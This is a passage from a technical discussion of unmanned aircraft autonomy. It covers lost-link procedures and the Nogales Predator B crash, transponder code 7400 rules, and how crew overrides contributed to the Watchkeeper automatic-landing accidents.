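No test fleet could fly three billion hours, but ten thousand processors, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate them in under two weeks. The resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated world. If the model contains no fuel leaks, the system will never mishandle one, however long the simulation runs. Similarly, the system in the 2006 demonstration had no health manager, so the demonstration could not test how well it diagnosed faults.

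There is some evidence that simulations are too optimistic. Johnson cites a study by Vogt and Udovic, who connected a simulated unmanned aircraft to an air traffic control simulator and ran seven kinds of emergency in eight traffic scenarios. The controllers coped using their existing procedures. Johnson, who worked from accident reports, was more pessimistic, and thought the difference might be partly due to the two kinds of evidence. Few simulations would include a crew that has learned to ignore its height alarm, for example. Johnson expected the truth to lie somewhere in between.

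Mathematical proof can fill part of the gap. In model checking, a computer searches every possible behaviour of a program, or of a model of it, for any that breaks a stated rule. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked a basic aircraft control system this way against selected British rules of the air. Engineers can examine the software that will make the decisions, which is an advantage over manned flight, where a test pilot may judge things differently from the pilot who later flies the aircraft. But the proof covers only the rules that somebody has written down, in a simplified version of the world.

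ASTRAEA tried to involve regulators before anyone had built an aircraft to certify. Its engineers took the Jetstream 31, which already had a European certificate, converted it to an unmanned aircraft on paper, and sent the amended documents to the Civil Aviation Authority for comment. According to ATI's account of the third phase, which continued this work, changing attitudes to the regulation of unmanned aircraft was harder than developing the technology.

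In 2015 Patchett and his colleagues wrote that no unmanned aircraft was ever likely to be certified on virtual evidence. They recommended using simulation to find the conditions in which the software performs poorly, so that test crews could concentrate on those instead of flying in easy weather. Simulation used this way can show that a Master Executive chooses well in the emergencies its designers have modelled, but establishing an accident rate close to that of manned aircraft would take many hours of real flight with the complete system in control.

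## Lost link: authority that passes when the radio fails

Authority already passes from ground controllers to unmanned aircraft whenever the control link fails. When the on-board computer stops receiving commands, it waits for a set time and then starts a preloaded plan, without anyone deciding at that moment to hand over control. This is much simpler than putting a complete on-board decision system in charge of an ordinary flight, which nobody has yet done.

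The human has to make any decisions before the link is lost, because afterwards neither a veto nor an approval can reach the aircraft. A function at PACT level 4 then works as if it were at level 5, and one at level 3 stops working. Most lost-link plans avoid this problem by being automatic, which leaves the computer little to decide.

### From silence to handback

The ground station sends messages continuously, even when the ground controller touches nothing, and the on-board computer checks that they arrive intact. When intact messages stop arriving, the computer starts a timer, which it resets if another one arrives.

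The link runs in two directions, and either can fail alone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), on a crash near Nogales, Arizona, defines a lost link as one in which the aircraft no longer receives commands. If only the link from the aircraft to the ground fails, the ground screens freeze, but the aircraft still responds to commands and its lost-link timer never starts. To start the lost-link plan, the ground controller then has to switch off the transmitter.

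Until the timer runs out, the aircraft normally continues on its last heading or towards its next waypoint. It then follows its lost-link plan. *Lost Link*, a page on the pilot training site CFI Notebook, lists the plan's minimum contents: a route, points to orbit, altitudes, communication procedures, and places to end the flight if nobody can recover the aircraft.

The Predator B in the Nogales accident, a 10,000-pound aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection flew along the Mexican border, had a typical lost-link plan. If it was well below its lost-link altitude, it turned to a preset heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds. It then flew toward a point 2.5 nautical miles away on that heading. Once it had reached the point and the altitude, or after 30 minutes, it joined a stored route. Its permit from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it to hold for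 30 minutes at each of a series of set locations leading toward its home airfield, until it reached restricted airspace near the base. The holds gave the crew time to restore the link, because without it the aircraft could not land and would circle until it ran out of fuel.

Small drones usually fly straight back to where they took off when they lose the radio link. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) reports tests of this at Fort Devens, Massachusetts, over hills that could block the radio signal. All the drones tested could return by GPS, but only one, the Skydio X2D, could also return by vision. A plan that depends on GPS is weakest when the same cause blocks both radio and satellite signals, as jamming in war can.

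When the link recovers, it is safer for the on-board system to keep control until the link has been steady for a while and the ground controller asks for control back. Returning control on the first good message would be simpler, but a flickering link would then make the aircraft keep switching between its plan and its ground controller, and each switch would turn the current position of the ground levers into a command. The ground controller also has to agree the next move with air traffic control, which may have cleared other traffic from the planned route.

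### How long to wait

The timer must distinguish short fades from real failures using only the length of the silence. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that an aircraft flies at 50 metres per second and loses its link for good on one flight in 100. It also has 20 brief outages per flight, with exponentially distributed lengths averaging 5 seconds. The chance that a brief outage lasts longer than *t* seconds is e^(−t/5), so a timer of *t* seconds starts, on average, 20 × e^(−t/5) needless returns per flight.

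| Timer | Needless returns per flight | Distance flown without commands | Share of expired timers that mean a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.7 | 500 m | 0.4% |
| 20 s | 0.37 | 1 km | 3% |
| 30 s | 0.05 | 1.5 km | 17% |
| 40 s | 0.007 | 2 km | 60% |

Each extra 10 seconds on the timer cuts needless returns by a factor of more than seven, while the aircraft flies only another 500 metres before the timer runs out. With a 10-second timer, the aircraft would leave its route two or three times on a typical flight, almost always needlessly. A long timer is therefore better if the next kilometre or two is safe. An aircraft cruising along a cleared route can probably wait 30 seconds, but one descending towards a runway, or one that a ground controller is steering by hand towards a hillside, cannot. The setting should therefore change with the phase of flight.

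The exponential assumption makes long timers look better than they are. Outages often have a physical cause. A ridge between the aircraft and the antenna, for example, can block the signal for minutes. An engineer would want records of outages on the actual route before choosing a timer length.

The length of the timer should also depend on the action it triggers. An aircraft that has begun to climb or circle can resume its task when the link returns, so a needless climb does little harm. If the same 10-second timer shut down the engine, the aircraft would be destroyed on about 19 flights out of 20.

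### What air traffic control needs to know

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by knowing where each one will be in the next few minutes. Under FAA guidance, control of a crewed aircraft whose radio has failed is "based on anticipated pilot actions". The pilot follows published rules, and the controller moves other aircraft out of the way. Lost-link procedures apply the same idea to an aircraft with no pilot on board.

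An unmanned aircraft can report a lost control link through its transponder, which answers radar with a four-digit code and usually the aircraft's height. In the United States and Britain, the code for a lost link is 7400. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* explains that the older codes do not fit because 7600, for radio failure, implies that a pilot can still see and steer, while 7700 declares a general emergency, which an unmanned aircraft following its plan may not be in.

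An air traffic controller can't tell from the transponder code which way the aircraft will turn. Under the Predator B's permit, the pilot had to immediately give air traffic control the aircraft's call sign, transponder code, lost-link profile, last known position, programmed airspeed, remaining fuel and route to its holding point. The pilot may have to make that call by telephone. *ATM integration* (Boyd and Grimal, 2021), a set of slides from the UN aviation agency ICAO, shows the radio path from air traffic control to the ground controller running through the aircraft, so a lost link can also cut off their conversation.

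Boyd and Grimal described lost-link plans as "one off" agreements between an operator and the air traffic services along its route. Controllers can manage these for one aircraft at a time, but Boyd and Grimal expected them to lose track as the number of flights grew. ICAO was therefore developing generic procedures, one set for arrivals and departures and another for cruising flight, with special versions for airports that need them.

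In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (2019), FAA researchers Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues tested a similar idea with ten air traffic controllers. They added lost-link routes to the published routes that crewed aircraft already follow into and out of airports, then simulated link failures during departure, arrival and cruise. The controllers rated the procedures as effective. The researchers concluded that procedures could vary between airports, for example in whether an aircraft circles before returning, but should be consistent at each airport.

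The simulated pilots kept normal voice contact throughout, which made the test easier than some real failures. The results still fit what controllers had told the FAA in earlier discussions, as Thompson and colleagues report. The controllers cared more about knowing the procedure than about which procedure it was, and they wanted only a few possibilities, such as continuing on the flight plan or diverting to a dedicated location.

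### The Predator B at Nogales

At about 3.50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, the Predator B crashed in the desert near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. As mentioned earlier, the ground software had frozen nine times in three months.

The ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the Border Patrol agent who worked the camera. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), each had a lever whose function depended on who was using the console. On the pilot's console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the agent normally left the lever there.

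When the pilot's console froze, he moved to the other one. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which required him to match the second console's levers to those on the first before transferring control. He transferred control at 3:32:57. The lever position that had set the camera now controlled the engine, and it closed the fuel valve. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared.

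The warning was little help because the same tone sounded for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought it meant the satellite link was lost. Engine data did not appear on the main display of the second console, so the pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why. He thought the second console might have frozen too. On the technician's advice, the crew switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link plan.

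So in this case people did decide to hand over control, and they did it by turning off the transmitter. The NTSB found from the recorded data that the second console was working. If the pilot had recognised the engine failure quickly, he should have been able to restart the engine by remote control, but he could not do so with the transmitter off.

Under the plan, the aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course, but with no engine it could only glide. It began the lost-link route while descending and soon dropped behind the terrain, out of reach of the ground antenna. The pilot's former instructor arrived, saw that the levers were in the wrong positions and tried to regain contact from both the main and a mobile ground station, but by then the aircraft was too low.

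When the engine stopped, the aircraft ran on battery power and shut down its satellite link and transponder to save electricity. The engine could not restart automatically, because the restart system worked only with the lever in the running position and the automatic ignition needed the satellite system that the aircraft had just switched off. Nobody had programmed the aircraft to reopen the fuel valve by itself. The designers had planned for a lost link and a stopped engine only as separate failures.

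Parts of the plan would have been poor even with a working engine. The pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the aircraft's reserved airspace began at 14,000 feet. Contractors had chosen the waypoints from an internet satellite map. Some of its images were one to three years old, and neither the contractors nor the agency had otherwise checked that the route avoided populated areas.

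The plan was meant to make the aircraft predictable to air traffic control, but it did not. When the transponder signal disappeared, the controller in Albuquerque blocked the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground. He expected the aircraft to take the same route home as in several earlier lost-link events. The pilot reported the lost link but not which profile the aircraft was following, and when asked where it was, he did not know. The agency had also changed some of its profiles without telling air traffic control.

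The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of the instructor who was supposed to be in the ground station. It also recommended a way to restart the engine without a direct radio path, either on board or through a backup satellite link. It asked for a transponder that would keep working after an engine failure and for lost-link plans that could end with a crash landing in a safe zone.

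Engineers also proposed blocking any transfer between consoles whose levers were in different positions. A similar mismatch contributed to an accident near Coventry, England, in March 2025. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports that a drone shut down in flight because of a software bug combined with a safety pilot's hand controller that had stayed at "disarm" since take-off.

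### Ending a flight on purpose

A lost-link plan also depends on accurate navigation. On 11 December 2025, an experimental fixed-wing drone took off over Salisbury Plain, a military training area in southern England, to test a new navigation module. Shortly after launch, the ground station lost command and control, and the aircraft flew out through its geofence, the boundary its software should have kept it inside. Attempts to recover accurate navigation failed. The operator confirmed the aircraft was not over a populated area and ordered it to terminate the flight. It dropped vertically and was wrecked, according to the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026).

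The module was supposed to navigate by camera and switch to an alternative such as GPS if the camera navigation failed. But the switching logic was inside the module, so the fault that disrupted the navigation also disabled the fallback. The operator could not tell whether the fault was in the hardware or the software. The operator later put a fallback in the flight control system, outside the module, and added a clear alert for the remote pilot when the position data look wrong.

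This seems to be the right correction, and it applies well beyond navigation. A program meant to detect another part's failure needs to run where that failure cannot stop it. At Nogales, similarly, the automatic ignition depended on equipment that the aircraft switched off when the engine stopped.

The termination worked because a person could still check the ground below and send one last command. Ordinary control had failed, but some link to the aircraft must have survived. When no link survives, only an on-board rule can end the flight, and such a rule may act quickly without checking what is underneath. In Durham in March 2025, one drone in a display of 540 climbed out of its geofence because of bad position and altitude estimates. Its motors cut out automatically at 196 metres. According to the AAIB, it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the zone the organisers had kept clear.

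The automatic cut-off prevented the drone from flying any farther, but it did not control where the drone fell. A larger aircraft could do better by gliding to a site surveyed beforehand, which is roughly what the NTSB wanted after Nogales. That requires reliable navigation, but a navigation failure may be the reason for ending the flight, in which case the aircraft may have to come down at once.

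### A fixed plan or on-board judgement

The argument for giving the aircraft more judgement is that conditions can change after somebody loads the plan. A storm may have moved across the return route, the aircraft may be leaking fuel and unable to get home, or another aircraft may be in the way. Patchett examined four cases in detail, including lost link, and concluded that they clearly showed the safety benefits of autonomous over automatic operation. At Nogales, a fixed plan sent an unpowered aircraft along a route it could not complete.

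A simple rule that reopened the fuel valve after an unexplained engine stop might have been enough to help there. But a closed fuel valve normally means somebody wants the engine off, perhaps because it is on fire. To restart the engine, the system would have to override the last command it had received, with nobody available to confirm the decision. It would need a reliable fire detector and permission, given before the flight, to ignore that command in stated conditions.

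Air traffic controllers reply that good judgement is of little use to other people if they cannot predict it. An aircraft that picks its own way round a storm may avoid the weather well but fly through airspace where a controller has just sent airliners. Crewed aviation gives this argument some support, because pilots can use their own judgement but must still follow published rules when their radio fails. However, in a working paper on radio failure, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA (2025)) proposed giving crews more flexibility, provided that controllers could still predict what they would do.

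Even a sensible reaction by the on-board system can cause trouble during a military interception. If an unmanned aircraft loses its link near a sensitive area, a fighter may fly up beside it to investigate. The detect-and-avoid system, which finds other traffic and keeps clear of it, may then turn the aircraft away from the fighter. Boyd and Grimal noted that an interceptor could find this suspicious. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026) describes amendments that would warn military crews that the system stays active during a lost link and may react to any aircraft nearby. An ICAO panel has thus accepted some on-board judgement during a lost link, and its response to the resulting unpredictability is to warn crews about it.

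Much of the disagreement disappears when each decision is considered separately. Restarting an engine or keeping the transponder powered doesn't take the aircraft off its expected path, so controllers have little reason to object. Avoiding an imminent collision changes the path, but only briefly, and a delay could be fatal. Choosing a new route or landing site is harder to settle because it can take the aircraft through someone else's airspace for an hour.

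For those decisions, the on-board system could choose between two or three plans that controllers already have. It might take the northern route home, or the southern one if its radar shows a storm to the north. It would still have to tell controllers which plan it had chosen, and code 7400 is the same for all of them. Without a message identifying the route, controllers would have to keep both routes clear until the aircraft turned, which is disruptive in busy airspace but may be acceptable over the sea.

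### The rules in 2026

Britain adopted code 7400 for air traffic controllers on 7 May 2026. The UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026) requires an operator flying beyond visual line of sight in controlled airspace to brief the affected air traffic units beforehand on what its aircraft will do if the link fails. If the link does fail, the remote pilot updates those units on its status and coordinates any manoeuvres with them once control returns. Controllers treat the aircraft as unknown if it departs from the briefed path or if they do not have its details. A companion UK CAA amendment requires radar displays to flash the label "LST LNK".

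American controllers have used the code for longer. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* notice reserved it for unmanned aircraft in 2016, and the current instructions are in *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems* of the FAA's handbook for controllers. A controller who sees 7400 looks up the lost-link procedure in the aircraft's certificate or authorisation, coordinates with others so that the aircraft can carry it out, and informs a supervisor when feasible. If the aircraft deviates from its programme, the controller follows the handbook's chapter on emergencies.

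The United States has not yet finished Part 108, its broader rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline.

International rules are further behind. ICAO had not recognised code 7400 when Britain introduced it, and Flightradar24 found no European equivalent. ICAO had planned to apply its standards for international operations of remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Diotalevi reports that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing them to November 2030 because of the time it needs to process the related material. The UK CAA expects ICAO's new radio-failure procedures,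 which will complement those for lost links, in November 2028. ICAO is still working on a common lost-link procedure, so British controllers still receive a separate briefing for each operation, similar to the one-off deals that Boyd and Grimal wanted to replace in 2021.

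## Automatic landing and human override: the Watchkeeper accidents

During an automatic landing, unlike after a lost link, the ground crew can normally still intervene while the on-board computer flies the aircraft. Three accidents to the British Army's Watchkeeper followed such interventions. In 2014 and 2015, the crews had disabled the computer's ability to abandon a landing, and the computer then registered that the aircraft had landed while it was still in the air. In 2018, the computer failed to detect that the aircraft had touched down and began to climb away, and the pilot cut the engine.

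Watchkeeper is a surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of almost 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kg. Thales UK won the contract to develop it in 2005, and Elbit Systems, the Israeli maker of the earlier Hermes 450, supplied the airframe. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the official investigation of the 2015 crash, gives the fullest account of how the aircraft lands.

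The crew works in a container near the runway. A pilot and a payload operator, who handles the cameras and radar, sit at the consoles, with a captain behind them. They plan the route as a list of waypoints and send commands to the aircraft, but only the flight computer directly moves the control surfaces, from take-off until the aircraft stops. An override on Watchkeeper therefore changes what the computer may do while it continues to fly the aircraft.

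### The landing, state by state

A radar beside the runway normally guides the aircraft down. If it fails, the aircraft can land by GPS. In both cases the flight computer works through a series of states, each with its own actions.

| State | When it begins | What the flight computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | On the circuit round the airfield | Flies the planned route at 65 knots |
| Intercept | At the connect point, the last waypoint of the route | Lowers the flaps, slows to about 55 knots, switches on two laser altimeters and steers towards the glide slope |
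| Approach | On the glide slope, a descent of 3 degrees | Follows the slope towards the runway |
| Semi-flare | 7 metres above the runway | Halves the descent angle and lines the aircraft up with the runway |
| Air jump | After a bounce | Repeats the semi-flare, or aborts if the bounce is too violent |
| Ground contact | Once the computer registers that the aircraft is down | Moves the tail surfaces to press the nosewheel onto the runway, and idles the engine |
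| Free roll | One second later | Rolls on until a hook catches a cable across the runway |

If something goes wrong between the connect point and free roll, the computer can abort the landing. It switches to take-off mode, flies the aircraft up to a go-around point and shows the crew the reason for the abort. The crew then decides whether to try again. The crew can also order an abort at any time with a dedicated key.

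The ground contact actions are safe only on the ground. Pushing the nose down helps an aircraft steer along a runway, but at 20 feet it causes a crash. The sequence therefore depends on the computer correctly detecting whether the wheels have touched down.

### How the computer detects the ground

Thales chose to infer touchdown from Watchkeeper's motion rather than detect it with a wheel switch. The Hermes 450 had such a switch, but it had sometimes failed, and the Army wanted Watchkeeper to use rough strips that would damage one. Watchkeeper did have a switch on its nosewheel, but it only kept the laser and radar from operating on the ground.

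The computer looked for a touchdown only during a short window, which normally opened when the laser altimeters read less than 1 metre. It then calculated

*a* − *q* > 7

where *a* measures the jolt, in metres per second squared, and *q* is the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. When the nose is dropping, *q* is negative. If the result stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registered a touch.

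In a normal landing the main wheels hit first, so *a* is positive, and the nose then drops, so *q* is negative. A jolt of 3 with the nose dropping at 5 degrees per second gives 3 − (−5) = 8, which exceeds 7 and passes the test. But if the nose drops fast enough, the aircraft can pass the test without a jolt. When the nose drops at 12 degrees per second and *a* is −4, meaning the aircraft is accelerating downward, the result is −4 − (−12) = 8. This happens when an aircraft pushes over into a descent.

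After a first touch, the computer checked for a bounce. If it detected less weight than normal, it changed the state to "air jump". Once the weight returned, the computer recorded the aircraft as on the ground and kept that record. Any abort reset the record to airborne.

A time limit partly protected against false touches. If the aircraft had not reached free roll within 2.8 seconds of the first low laser reading, the computer aborted, and the crew saw the message "land status timeout".

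### The master override

The inquiry lists 20 conditions that could make the computer abort. The crew could suppress twelve of these individually by selecting an override before the approach. The other eight, including the time limit on touchdown, had no individual override.

The master override suppressed all 20. Thales recommended it for landings where another circuit would put people at greater risk, such as when fuel is nearly exhausted. Once the crew selected it, the computer could still fly and land the aircraft but could no longer abort the landing. The landing remained fully automatic on the PACT scale, and the crew's ability to abort was the only safeguard left.

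The master override could also make the computer open the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of 1. This happened when the computer found a fault or disagreement in the laser altimeters late in the approach and stopped using them. The engineers did this to allow for errors in GPS height, but it gave the computer much longer in which it could register a gust as a landing.

### WK031: a gust over the runway

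On 16 October 2014, civilian operators were flying Watchkeeper WK031 from West Wales Airport on a training flight. They ended the flight after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were forecast. According to FlightGlobal's report of the inquiry, they worried that a wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and make the computer abort the landing. They selected the override for altimeter disagreement and then the master override.

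They were right to worry about the altimeters. Reflections from the wet surface produced false readings, and the touchdown window opened at 20 metres. A gust then moved the aircraft enough to pass the touch test while it was still in the air. At 10 to 15 feet the tail pushed the nose down, and the aircraft dived into the runway.

At that moment the computer had full control of the landing, and only the crew could have stopped it. They had no reason to, because the system showed no alert and indicated that the aircraft had landed, according to International Business Times' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. The crew learned of the accident from a crash call on the airport's radio frequency, then tried to cut the engine, with no effect.

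In February 2015, before the inquiry panel had finished its investigation, its concerns about the landing software led to formal safety advice. The Ministry of Defence's project team treated the issue as one of the aircraft's usefulness, not safety. The team reasoned that a similar crash would probably happen on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and that the same weather was unlikely to recur.

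The Army resumed flying in March. That summer Thales suggested several changes, including adding a physical wheel sensor and altering or removing touchdown detection when the master override was on. None were made, because the project team was waiting for the inquiry's report and Thales was waiting for the project team. The report came out in August 2016, nine months after the Army lost another aircraft in much the same way.

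### WK006: on the ground at 325 feet

WK006 took off from Boscombe Down, in Wiltshire, at about 11.05 a.m. on 2 November 2015, in fog with visibility of 150 metres. The captain, an instructor with 92 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper, wanted to show the pilot and the payload operator, who had both recently qualified, how the system coped with poor weather.

When they returned in the afternoon, the ground radar had failed, so the aircraft had to land by GPS. There was cloud beneath the connect point. Cloud was known to cause false warnings that the aircraft was too close to the ground, so the crew's checklist required them to select an override called "altitude deviation". The labels for altitude deviation and ground proximity had been swapped, which was a known fault.

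On the first approach, the lasers reflected off the cloud and gave heights of 0.53 and 0.85 metres when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. The touchdown window opened, but the aircraft did not touch down, and the computer aborted the landing after 2.8 seconds. The crew repeated the command to land, expecting the aircraft to rejoin the approach. Instead, it turned towards the start of the landing route, and they ordered a manual abort.

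On the second approach the computer registered a false touch and a false bounce, and again aborted when the time ran out. The crew saw the same timeout message both times. They discussed this with the authorising officer, who had approved the flight, and selected the master override at 15:45:40. The table shows the third approach.

| Time | Height | What the flight computer recorded or did |
|---|---|---|
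| 15:49:46.0 | 362 ft | Reached the connect point. The lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the touchdown window opened |
| 15:49:47.2 | | Registered a touch as the nose dropped towards the glide slope, then a bounce |
| 15:49:48.8 | | Reached the time limit, but the master override prevented an abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 ft | Recorded the aircraft as on the ground |
| 15:50:25.5 | 136 ft | Found that the laser readings were unreliable and stopped using them |
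| 15:50:46.3 | 23 ft | Began the semi-flare, then went straight to ground contact |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 ft | Hit the runway with the nose 35 degrees down |

For almost a minute, the computer's false record that the aircraft was on the ground did no harm, because the aircraft was still following the glide slope. At 136 feet the computer rejected the laser readings but kept the record based on them. It also had a height measurement from other sensors, accurate to well within a metre at the end, but the software did not compare this height with the record.

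The crew could have aborted at any point in that minute, which would have reset the record. Their screens had briefly shown "air jump" and then the timeout message, which were clues to the error for anyone who knew the landing logic well. The crew could not check by eye because visibility on the runway was 200 metres.

The inquiry panel named three causes: cloud at the connect point, use of the laser readings there, and flawed software logic. It listed selecting the master override as one of 11 contributory factors and called the decision premature. By the inquiry's figures, WK006 had taken off with 79 kg of fuel and burned about 6 kg an hour, so it could have stayed up for roughly seven more hours without using its reserve. The crew could have waited or asked the manufacturer for advice.

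Waiting had its own problems, because sunset was an hour away and the ground team was out of practice at night operations. The weather improved slightly an hour after the crash, but only to a category that permits cloud at 200 feet. Cloud that low could still have been below the connect point and caused false laser readings on the next approach. Advice from someone who understood the software would probably have helped more than waiting.

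The panel recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown or begin its post-landing actions while the aircraft was airborne. It also asked for a review of every way a false touch could arise, real weather limits for landing, a proper manual for crews, and training for authorising officers.

### WK050: the go-around nobody let finish

The accident of 13 June 2018 began with the opposite error. WK050 was on a test flight at West Wales Airport when it touched down beyond its planned landing point. The computer did not register the touchdown, and as the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and the aircraft climbed. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) reports that the pilot then cut the engine at 12 metres (about 40 feet), and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree near a school,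 900 metres beyond where it should have landed.

The computer had authority to abort the landing, and aborting was correct given what it had recorded, because an aircraft that runs out of runway without having landed should go around. The pilot had authority to cut the engine, and the system carried out the command. An aircraft whose engine is cut at 40 feet is too low to do anything except come down ahead. The official report concluded that the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could then have made another approach.

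Press accounts do not explain why the pilot cut the engine. Doing so is sensible when an aircraft has landed and is about to run off the end of a runway, but dangerous once the wheels have left the ground. A pilot who expected the landing roll to continue would have had only seconds to recognise that the aircraft was flying again. The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed parts of the report before releasing it, partly to protect a contractor's commercial interests. Thales said at the time that it had already dealt with the vast majority of the recommendations from the Watchkeeper investigations.

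### Too much power, or too little information?

One response to these accidents is to argue that the crews should have had less power to intervene. Without the master override, WK006 would not have crashed on its third approach, because the computer would have aborted the landing as it had twice before. WK050 would have climbed away safely if the pilot had not intervened. In WK031, the touchdown window would normally not have opened until a height of 1 metre.

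But on WK006 the automatic abort was protecting the aircraft from an error in the same software. Without an override, the aircraft would have kept aborting its landings in that cloud until it ran out of fuel. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, accepted that a crew might need to force a landing as a last resort (Defence Safety Authority, 2016). Removing the override would have made the crash on that approach less likely, but it would not have given the crew a safe way to land.

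The alternative explanation is that the crews lacked the knowledge to use their power well, and the WK006 inquiry found a good deal of evidence for this. The technical manual wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. The Army's operating limits set no minimum cloud base or visibility for landing. Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own flights at West Wales because of cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the Army crews at Boscombe Down. The authorising officer had 435 hours on Watchkeeper but no specific training in approving such flights. He did not put on a headset during the discussion in the ground station, so he could not fully examine the crew's plan.

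Training would have had to cover a great deal, however. The inquiry panel interviewed the manufacturers and read the software specification under supervision, yet Garwood reported that the panel never understood the landing logic well enough to rule out further faults. It seems unreasonable to expect a crew to work out that logic in four minutes when specialists could not fully understand it in months. After two later crashes, another head of the authority, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, criticised the Ministry and Thales for giving "a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper", as Janes reported.

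The case for giving the crew better information is stronger than the case for giving them less power. A line on the screen reading "computer state: on ground; height: 325 feet" would have been more useful than anything in a manual, because it would have shown them the contradiction at once. Software that can display that contradiction can also prevent the aircraft from pitching its nose down while it is well above the runway, which is what the inquiry's first recommendation amounts to.

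WK050 shows the limit of such a fix. A stricter touchdown test registers fewer false touches but misses more real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the motion test wrongly registers a touch once in 1,000 landings and misses a real one once in 1,000, and that a separate height check has the same error rates. If the computer requires both to register a touch, and their errors are independent, false touches fall to one in a million while missed touches rise to about two in 1,000. This is an improvement if a missed touch leads only to a go-around, but not if the crew doesn't expect the go-around and cuts the engine.

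### One protection or all of them

The WK006 crew's problem was the time limit on touchdown, which they could suppress only by suppressing all the other protections too. One of those protections would normally have aborted the landing when the computer found the laser readings unreliable at 136 feet, about 20 seconds before the dive, and the abort would have cleared the false record. An override for the time limit alone would therefore probably have saved the aircraft on that approach.

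Limiting the crew to narrow overrides might not have saved the aircraft on the next approach. They would have seen a third abort, this time for an altimeter fault, which had its own override. If they had selected it, the same crash could have followed. The WK031 crew added overrides this way, starting with the altimeters. Narrow overrides slow people down and show them which protection they are giving up, but a crew that treats each abort as a nuisance can still remove the protections one at a time.

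A single switch also makes sense for a crew with ten minutes of fuel and several failing sensors. They should not have to work through 12 overrides and hope that none of the other eight conditions stops the landing. For them, a damaged aircraft on the runway is better than one that crashes somewhere beyond it. The WK006 crew, however, used the emergency switch when they had hours of fuel left.

A better design would separate the conditions that stop a landing from the information the computer needs to carry one out. A crew can judge the risk of landing off-centre when it overrides an abort for poor GPS accuracy. But there is no benefit in letting an aircraft begin its landing roll at 20 feet, so no override should affect the check for touchdown. Thales suggested a similar change, altering touchdown detection under the master override, though removing that detection altogether would leave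 the aircraft unable to tell when to idle its engine.

When a crew had selected an individual override and the aircraft met the condition that the override suppressed, the screen still displayed "landing aborted" while the aircraft continued to land. A crew could reasonably take that to mean a go-around had begun. The message would be clearer if it named the suppressed condition and showed that the landing was continuing. Another improvement would be for overrides to expire after each approach. On WK006, the altitude deviation override stayed on from before the first approach until the crash. If it had expired, the crew would have had to reconsider it.

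### Are automatic landings safer than landings by hand?

Watchkeeper's accident record is not enough to judge whether it is wise to let an aircraft land itself. Forces News reported that by 2019 crashes had wrecked five of the 54 aircraft the Army bought. Three of the five were lost in the landing accidents described here, and in all three the crew had overridden or interrupted the automatic system. But the count leaves out the landings that went well. Crews were also most likely to use the master override in bad weather, when landing was already more dangerous, so weather explains part of the link between overrides and crashes.

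US Air Force crews landed the Predator by hand, while the US Army's Gray Eagle, a later design from the same manufacturer, takes off and lands automatically. If the Gray Eagle has fewer landing accidents than the Predator, automation is an obvious explanation, but the newer aircraft, its different engine, and its crews' different training and bases could also account for the difference.

The usual measure, accidents per 100,000 flight hours, also distorts the comparison, because an aircraft lands once per flight however long the flight lasts. If two fleets each lose one aircraft in every 5,000 landings, a fleet that flies for 20 hours at a time has one landing loss per 100,000 hours, and a fleet that flies for four hours at a time has five. The second fleet would look five times as dangerous, although its landings are equally safe. A fair comparison should use accidents per landing and count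 a go-around that ends in a crash as a failed landing.

*An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* (2007), by Kevin Williams, a researcher at the FAA, surveys controls that range from stick and throttle to waypoints. Because the controls differ so much, a high accident rate among hand-flown aircraft could come from confusing levers and screens as easily as from the difficulty of landing by hand. One such lever stopped the Predator B's engine at Nogales.

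The best way to test whether people or computers should land unmanned aircraft would be to compare manual and automatic landings by one type of aircraft, on the same runways and in similar weather. Watchkeeper's crew had no means of landing it by hand, so this comparison was impossible, and the accidents are weak evidence that people should do the landing. They are much better evidence about what happens when a person can abort an automatic landing, or prevent the computer from aborting it, without clear information about the aircraft's state.

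### What became of Watchkeeper

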